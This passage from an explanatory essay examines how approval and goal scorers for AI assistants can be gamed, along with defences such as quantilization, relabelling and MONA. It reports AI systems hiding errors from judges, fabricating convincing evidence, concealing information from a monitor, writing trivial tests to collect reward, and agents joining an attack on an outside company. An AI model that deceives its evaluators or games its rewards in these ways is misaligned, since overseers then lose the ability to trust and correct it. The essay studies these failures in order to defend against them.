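A second scorer can also check the winner's score without taking part in the choice. If its errors are independent of the first scorer's, its estimate for the winner is unbiased, because it wasn't used to select that goal. In the example with 100 equally good goals, the winner would average 2.51 from the first scorer and zero from the second. The check needs only one extra score per decision. It stops working if the assistant keeps trying new winners until one scores well with the second scorer, because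 the second scorer is then part of the selection.

*Pessimistic* selection means ranking goals by the low end of their possible scores, as Siththaranjan and colleagues did. Suppose an ensemble's scores have a standard deviation of 0.10 for the clear-out and only 0.01 for the meeting. Subtracting one standard deviation puts the clear-out at 0.54 and the meeting at 0.61, so the meeting ranks higher at any n. Aouad and colleagues describe a supporting theoretical result by Zhu and colleagues (2023), who showed that training on the best-fitting reward can fail where training on a pessimistic estimate succeeds, provided that the comparisons cover the right options. Aouad and colleagues also list work by Huang and colleagues (2025) on best-of-n selection among the methods that can reduce overoptimisation.

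Pessimism helps only if the scorer is uncertain about the goals it overrates. If the clear-out's scores varied by only 0.01, subtracting the spread would leave it in first place. In the earlier result for diffusion-based scorers, subtracting part of the spread barely improved the choice of harmless answers, so pessimism may not help much in practice. It also makes an assistant more conventional, because it lowers the scores of sensible goals that are unfamiliar.

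### Choosing at random from the top

*Quantilization* picks at random from the top-scoring fraction of proposals instead of taking the highest scorer. With 100 proposals, the assistant might pick from the top ten. In Gans's example, about two of those ten would be clear-outs and eight would be meetings, so the expected acceptability would be 0.80, compared with 0.47 for taking the highest scorer. Picking from the top 50 raises this to about 0.87, because clear-outs make up a smaller share of that group.

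Quantilization guarantees a limit on expected harm that doesn't depend on the scorer. If the assistant picks at random from the top tenth of the goals the generator might propose, no goal can become more than ten times as likely as before, so the expected harm is at most ten times that of acting on an unselected proposal. Best-of-ten selection has the same limit, but with quantilization the assistant can consider 100 or 1,000 candidates without the limit rising to 100 or 1,000 times.

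The guarantee depends on how often the generator's unselected proposals are harmful. If one in 1,000 would do serious harm, the guarantee limits the risk only to one in 100, which is far too high for an assistant that acts dozens of times a day. The original limit also no longer holds if developers train the generator on the scores, because the limit is then relative to the new generator. Quantilization doesn't protect an assistant from heavy-tailed errors either. Kwa and colleagues' theorem about selecting above a minimum score covers this case, and it implies that the benefit of selection disappears as the top fraction gets very small.

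Choosing at random from the top-scoring tenth of goals gives some protection against scoring errors, but it loses value when the scorer is good. If true values and errors both have a variance of 1, the highest-scoring of 100 goals has an expected true value of 1.77, compared with about 1.24 for a random choice from the top tenth. Giving up about 30% of the benefit is reasonable for goals that could do damage, but it's probably unnecessary for goals like sending meeting invitations.

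### Fresh labels on the winners

The most direct defence is to have people judge the goals that the assistant has selected and then retrain the scorer on those judgements. This is more efficient than judging random proposals. In Gans's example, about two of 100 random proposals are clear-outs, compared with about 87 of 100 winners of best-of-100 selection, so one batch of labels would give the scorer plenty of evidence about the proposal it most overrates. If retraining brought the clear-out's score below the meeting's, best-of-100 selection would choose a meeting almost every time, and expected acceptability would rise from 0.47 to 0.90.

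Real scorers have more than one blind spot, and correcting one can leave another at the top. Gao and colleagues used their formula to project the effect of retraining the scorer k times at equal distances during reinforcement learning:

R(d) = d × (α − β × log d + β × log k)

Retraining for k rounds adds β × d × log k to the gain, so going from one round to two adds as much as going from eight to sixteen. The researchers didn't test this projection, which assumes that α and β stay the same in every round. In the projection, retraining doesn't change α, so the optimizer's curse remains after any number of rounds. Later experiments summarised by Wang, Tian and colleagues fit the general pattern, in that repeated retraining slowed overoptimisation but each round helped less than the one before.

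Fresh labels can also show, without retraining, how much selection has inflated the scores. If the scorer predicts that people will accept 90% of the winners and they accept only 70%, the inflation is 20 percentage points. A developer can track this gap each week and reduce n, or pause training, when it widens. Unlike the scores, the gap would have revealed the decline in Gans's example, as long as the people judging the winners could tell that clearing out the folder was a bad idea.

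## Can a description of a goal show that pursuing it is safe?

A description of a goal can be enough to show that pursuing it would do harm, but is rarely enough to show that it would be safe. Better training won't change this, because even a scorer that predicted human verdicts perfectly would repeat every mistake people make. People who read "tidy the shared folder" don't know how the assistant will do it or what the description leaves out.

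### Harmful ways to reach a harmless goal

Someone who approves the goal of getting an overdue invoice paid probably imagines a polite reminder. But the chance of serious harm from a goal is an average over all the methods the assistant might use:

h(goal) = Σ_m P(m | goal) × h(m)

where P(m | goal) is the probability that the assistant uses method m and h(m) is the chance that this method does serious harm. Suppose a polite reminder does serious harm one time in 1,000, and a threat to embarrass the client in public does so half the time. If the assistant makes the threat in 1% of cases, h is about 0.006 and the goal passes a limit of 0.01. If an update leads it to make the threat in 10% of cases, h rises to about 0.051, although the wording of the goal hasn't changed. A safety score for a goal is therefore valid only for a particular assistant.

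The problem grows as assistants become more capable, because they find methods that no annotator would imagine. Some intermediate goals, such as getting more access or information, help with almost anything. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents working on assigned tasks in a cybersecurity test attacked an outside company, Hugging Face. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scoring them, and that they joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their tasks.

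### Consequences that nobody foresaw

Drexler concedes that approval models can miss unforeseen consequences, but replies that they can still assess the consequences a system predicts and intends, including those of misguided or perverse plans. Suppose an assistant has the goal of reducing a user's unread messages to zero and plans to delete them all. The deletion is part of the plan, so the assistant needs no foresight to predict it, and a decent model of approval would reject it. Drexler thinks concrete models of what people find acceptable could prevent many of these over-literal readings of goals.

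The reply works only if the scorer is given the intended consequences. "Reduce unread messages to zero" doesn't include them, so the reply is an argument for scoring plans. It also doesn't help with side effects that neither the assistant nor the annotator expects. Suppose the payroll program reads some of the duplicate files in the shared folder, and nobody in the office remembers this. If 97% of people would approve of deleting the duplicates, a perfect scorer gives the deletion 0.97, even though it would stop the staff from being paid.

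To limit side effects, Drexler points to proposals for AI systems that keep their overall impact low. A model of approval can help by indicating which effects people regard as significant, so that an assistant can avoid causing large changes of that kind. A simpler precaution is to move the duplicates to an archive for a month before deleting them. Payroll would still fail, but somebody could restore the files even if nobody had foreseen the problem.

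### Judges who see part of what happened

The assistant often knows more about what happened than the annotators judging it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out what training on human feedback does in that case. Earlier work by Siththaranjan and colleagues studied a different case, in which the model lacks information about its annotators.

In their analysis, the judge sees an observation o, such as a log, and forms a belief B(s | o) about which sequence of events s produced it. The judge then compares two observations by their expected value under that belief:

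V(o) = Σ_s B(s | o) × G(s)

P(o preferred to o′) = σ(V(o) − V(o′))

where G(s) is the true value of the events. Ordinary training treats these choices as if they revealed G, so it rewards the assistant for producing logs that look good.

One of their examples is an assistant that installs software and can suppress error messages. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the installation succeeds half the time. Success is worth 6, failure −5, and skipping the installation 0. Suppressing errors lowers the value by 1 whether or not the installation succeeds, because later problems are harder to diagnose. Installing openly is then worth 0.5 on average, and installing with errors suppressed is worth −0.5, the worst of the three options.

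The judge sees only the log. It values a log that shows a successful installation at 6. If the log doesn't mention the installation, the judge assigns a 90% chance to the assistant having skipped it and a 10% chance to the assistant having hidden a failure, so it values the log at −0.6. Suppressing errors therefore appears to be worth (6 − 0.6) / 2 = 2.7, while installing openly appears to be worth 0.5, so training would teach the assistant to hide its errors. Installing openly would look better only if the judge put the chance of a hidden failure above 83%.

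Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*. The assistant gains approval by making the judge overestimate it more than the best policy would. The opposite fault is *overjustification*, in which the assistant gives up real value to stop the judge from underestimating it. Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a doctoral student who spends a weekly meeting proving that last week's work was done, leaving no time to plan the next steps. They prove that if events fully determine what the judge sees, and training favours a worse policy over one that is truly the best, the favoured policy must show at least one of these faults.

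A goal scorer that predicts people's verdicts without error still has the same weakness, because the text of a proposal is also an observation. A proposal that omits a side effect can look exactly like one for a goal that has none. If developers train the generator on the scores, it will learn to omit whatever lowers them.

Knowing what the judges believe would help only partly. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors. Suppose the judge thinks these two cases are equally likely and values the log at 6. The judge could value both cases at 6, or could value an ordinary success at 1 and one with suppressed errors at 11. Both pairs average 6, so both fit every choice the judge could make, and even unlimited feedback can't rule out the second. An assistant trained on the second pair would learn to suppress errors.

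In four small simulated cases, ordinary training never found the best behaviour, while training that took account of the judge's beliefs found it in three. Lang and colleagues attribute one of those three successes to luck. A real developer would have to estimate each annotator's beliefs. Lang and colleagues also suggest mixing quick judgements with a few slower ones based on full information, which seems more practical for goals. An annotator who checks the full information behind one proposal in fifty may discover what the other descriptions leave out.

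### Does training make wrong answers more convincing?

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with real people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). They trained one language model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. The first model's reward came from a model of human judgements, either of similar arguments or of chatbot answers in general. A pilot study had shown that people check code with a few simple tests, so they rewarded the second model when its programs passed the two simplest tests available.

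The researchers then recruited 35 people to judge answers and ten students to judge programs, allowing three minutes per answer and ten minutes per program. The evaluators didn't know whether an output came from before or after training. The last two columns of the table show how often they accepted a wrong output as correct.

| Task | Source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
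|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading | General chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely improved correctness. Afterward, the reading model invented more believable evidence and argued more consistently for its wrong answers. The wrong programs became harder to read and often passed all the tests that the evaluators wrote themselves. The evaluators used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the programs written after training, so they hadn't become lazier. Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness, and these models misled people far less often when they were wrong, which suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem.

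In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) dispute how much this shows about normal training. They inspected the code and found that it cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the questions became unanswerable. The reward model didn't receive the passages at all, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it. Wen and colleagues told Chandna and colleagues that limited information was part of the design, because real evaluators can't check everything either.

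Chandna and colleagues reran the reading task with the general reward model, using a newer language model and giving both models the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept the newer model but removed the passages, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy didn't return. The missing text explains why the model couldn't learn to answer correctly, but it doesn't fully explain why the original model got worse. They didn't repeat the study with human evaluators or rerun the programming task, and they accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

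The criticism makes the experiment weaker evidence about chatbots but more relevant to goal scorers. A reward model that scores an argument without access to the passage is much like a scorer that rates "delete the duplicates" without access to the folder. The rerun also suggests fixing this by giving the scorer and the assistant the information that determines whether the answer is right.

### Are preferences the right target?

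A judge with complete information about a goal may still assess whether people want it rather than whether it is safe. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) criticise the common assumption that an AI system is safe if it satisfies people's preferences. They argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, which a record of someone choosing A over B leaves out. The standard theory of rational choice also doesn't distinguish acceptable preferences from unacceptable ones. For example, a manager may sincerely want an AI assistant to read the staff's private messages, and a scorer that predicted this manager's preferences perfectly would give that goal a high score.

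Another objection is that some values can't be put on a single scale. Suppose a user has no preference between protecting a client's privacy (A) and warning a colleague about the client's debts (B). Offered a slightly better form of privacy protection (A+), the user prefers it to A but still can't choose between A+ and B. No single score can represent this, because A and A+ would both need the same score as B, yet the user prefers A+ to A. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest using ranges or several numbers instead, which can leave two options unranked.

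People also make systematic errors when they choose, such as misjudging very small probabilities. An annotator who accepts a goal with a 0.1% chance of disaster may care little about the disaster or may underestimate how likely it is. The choice alone doesn't show which, and the two explanations would justify different safety scores.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning an AI system with standards that suit its social role and that the people affected have negotiated and agreed on. A goal scorer could keep the same model and training method, but the question for annotators would change from "Would you like the assistant to do this?" to "Is an office assistant allowed to do this?" The manager who wants to read private messages may well answer yes to the first question and no to the second.

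The best defence of preference data is that it provides evidence about such standards, even if it doesn't define them. People often find it easier to judge a case than to state the rule that covers it, and somebody has to apply any agreed rule to cases that nobody considered when writing it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also accept that learned rewards can suit narrow tasks where people are willing to weigh their values against one another. Choosing between two meeting times is such a task. Preference data therefore seems adequate for ranking routine suggestions, but it is a poor basis for deciding what an assistant may do to people who took no part in the labelling.

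### When the assistant changes what people want

Kanwal and Tran (2026) raise a different problem in *Constructive Alignment*: AI systems help to shape the preferences they learn from. They distinguish immediate wants, practical goals, long-term commitments and general values, all of which can conflict and change. A user who clicks "accept" on a busy morning probably reveals more about an immediate want than about the others. Asking users what they prefer can also influence their answer. In a classic experiment, people favoured a medical treatment more when they heard its survival rate than when they heard the equivalent death rate. People also tend to value an option more after they have chosen it.

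Suppose 60% of users are happy in January to let the assistant answer routine mail without showing them, and 90% are happy by December. A scorer retrained every month could be perfectly calibrated all year. The users may have learned that the assistant is reliable, or they may have lost the habit of checking, but their acceptances look the same either way. Comparing predicted with actual acceptance can reveal overoptimisation, but it won't detect this change because both figures rise together.

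People's preferences also change when they learn something, so preventing all influence isn't a sensible aim. Kanwal and Tran point out that schools and public health campaigns shape preferences deliberately. They propose judging how preferences develop over time, including whether people would endorse the changes on reflection and whether manipulation contributed. The argument is conceptual, and much of its support comes from research on human choice and on media, so we can't use it to estimate how large the effect would be in an office. A developer could get a rough estimate by also asking people who have never used the assistant. If newcomers still accept only 60% of the unseen replies in December, using the assistant has probably changed what its users accept.

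### What the alternatives need to know

A developer can assess something more specific than a goal, or estimate something other than approval. The two options require different information and fix different faults.

| What the system assesses | What it needs to know | Fault it removes or reduces | Fault that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole plan | The methods the assistant intends to use | Approving a goal without seeing a harmful method | Omitted steps and unforeseen effects |
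| Each step before it happens | The current situation and the proposed step | Departures from the approved plan | Steps that are harmful only in combination |
| Each step's prospects, during training | Where the step is likely to lead | Reward for tricks that take several steps | Single bad steps that the judge approves |
| The probability of harm | How the world will respond, and what counts as harm | Reliance on the judge's foresight and wishes | Rare events and disputed definitions of harm |

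Scoring the plan for collecting the invoice would reveal the threat if the plan mentions it. But plans change when a client doesn't reply or a file is missing. Scoring each step accounts for those changes but can miss how steps combine. For example, the assistant might share a folder with an outside contractor and, a week later, move the draft figures into it. Sharing the folder is fine, and moving the figures would be too if the folder were private. A scorer can detect the danger in the second step only if it has a record of the first.

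Scoring the goal first is still useful because it takes little compute, while a single goal may have several plans and dozens of steps to score. A goal scorer can reject "send the client list to a competitor" without a plan, because no method would make that acceptable.

### Approval from a far-sighted overseer

Checking steps doesn't remove the assistant's reason to set up a harmful combination. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent gets credit for an action's effect on all its later rewards, so it can learn to do something now that makes a later evaluation easier to cheat. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a training method that removes this credit. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. At each step the agent maximises only

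r_now + r_approval

where r_now is the immediate reward and r_approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer must give this estimate without seeing what the action leads to.

In one MONA experiment, a language model writes tests for a program and then writes the program itself. It earns one reward for valid tests and another for a program that passes them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that thorough and trivial tests both earn 1 for validity, but the program then earns an average of 0.6 if the tests are thorough and 1.0 if they are trivial. Ordinary training favours trivial tests because their total reward is 2.0, compared with 1.6 for thorough ones. Under MONA, an overseer who understands what tests are for might add 0.5 for thorough tests and 0.1 for trivial ones. The first step then earns 1.5 for thorough tests and 1.1 for trivial ones,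 so training favours thorough tests. The overseer doesn't need to notice that trivial tests make the program's reward easier to earn, because the first step isn't rewarded for making the second one easier.

In the real experiment, the model given ordinary training wrote tests that all had the same right answer, so a useless program could pass them. The model trained with MONA had a lower measured reward but did much better on separate, high-quality tests. In a second experiment, the model summarised loan applications and then decided on them, while a monitor checked the summaries for mentions of nationality. The model learned to hide the applicant's nationality in its wording under ordinary training but not under MONA. A third experiment, in a simple grid world, gave a similar result for an agent that could block the camera that measured its success. Farquhar and colleagues designed all three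 tasks to make such tricks possible, and the two with language models had only two steps each. The results therefore show that the mechanism works, but not how well it would work in an office.

A goal scorer can provide this kind of approval if its training labels come from people who judged each proposal before anyone acted on it. If the labels record whether users were satisfied afterwards, the assistant again has an incentive to make outcomes look good. Farquhar and colleagues found that tricks over several steps can reappear when approval depends on outcomes. But a judge who can't use outcomes may keep approving the deletion that stops payroll. A developer therefore has to weigh the benefit of learning from outcomes against the incentive it creates.

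MONA can't correct an individual bad action that the overseer likes. The agent also still has an incentive to manipulate the overseer's opinion of its current step, so a misleading proposal can win approval, as it could from an ordinary scorer. Nor will the agent learn good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues mention a move by the Go program AlphaGo that baffled experts at first but turned out to be brilliant. Because of this limitation, they advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, whose risks they considered limited. The attack on Hugging Face came 18 months later, and the added safety may now justify the lost performance.

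### Estimating harm instead of approval

A developer could also replace the question "would people approve of this plan?" with "how likely is this plan to do harm?" This separates two things that an approval score mixes together. If e stands for the possible outcomes, then

P(harm | plan) = Σ_e P(e | plan) × P(people would call e harmful)

The first factor is a prediction about the world, and only the second depends on people's judgments. In the payroll example, a model that could inspect the office's software might detect that the payroll program uses some of the duplicates and estimate a 30% chance that payroll would fail. If 90% of people would call a failed payroll serious harm, the deletion has at least a 27% chance of causing harm, even though 97% of people would have approved it beforehand.

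This approach is easier for human judges because they don't have to imagine a goal's consequences. "The staff didn't get paid" is much easier to judge than "delete the duplicate files". Developers can also check the predictions against actual outcomes without asking anyone's opinion. And appealing to the user's wishes doesn't help a proposal unless the wording also misleads the model about what will happen.

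But predicting the world is usually harder than predicting opinions. Severe harms are also too rare to provide many examples, so the estimates are likely to be least accurate where a limit of 0.01 most depends on them. People still have to decide what counts as harm, and a definition that covers lost files and unpaid staff may leave out a user gradually losing the habit of checking. The estimate also applies only to the plan the model receives, so even a perfect estimate won't account for steps the assistant omits from that plan or changes it makes after the check.
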